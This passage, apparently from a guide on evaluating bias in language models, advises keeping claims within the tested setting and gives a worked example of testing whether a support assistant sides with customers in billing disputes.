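7. **The scope of the claim.** Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. "Wrote left-leaning opinion pieces under nine of ten prompts" is such a claim, while "is left-wing" goes much further.

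Suppose the software company wants to know whether its assistant, which answers from the manual, sides with customers in billing disputes. It could write ten statements, such as "A customer who forgot to cancel should get a refund", and a reversed version of each. Testing all 20 in five wordings and two option orders takes 200 runs. The company should then give the assistant 50 realistic complaints, using its actual system prompt and examples, and read the replies. If the assistant agrees with both a statement and its opposite, the company should ignore the questionnaire and judge the assistant by its replies to the complaints.
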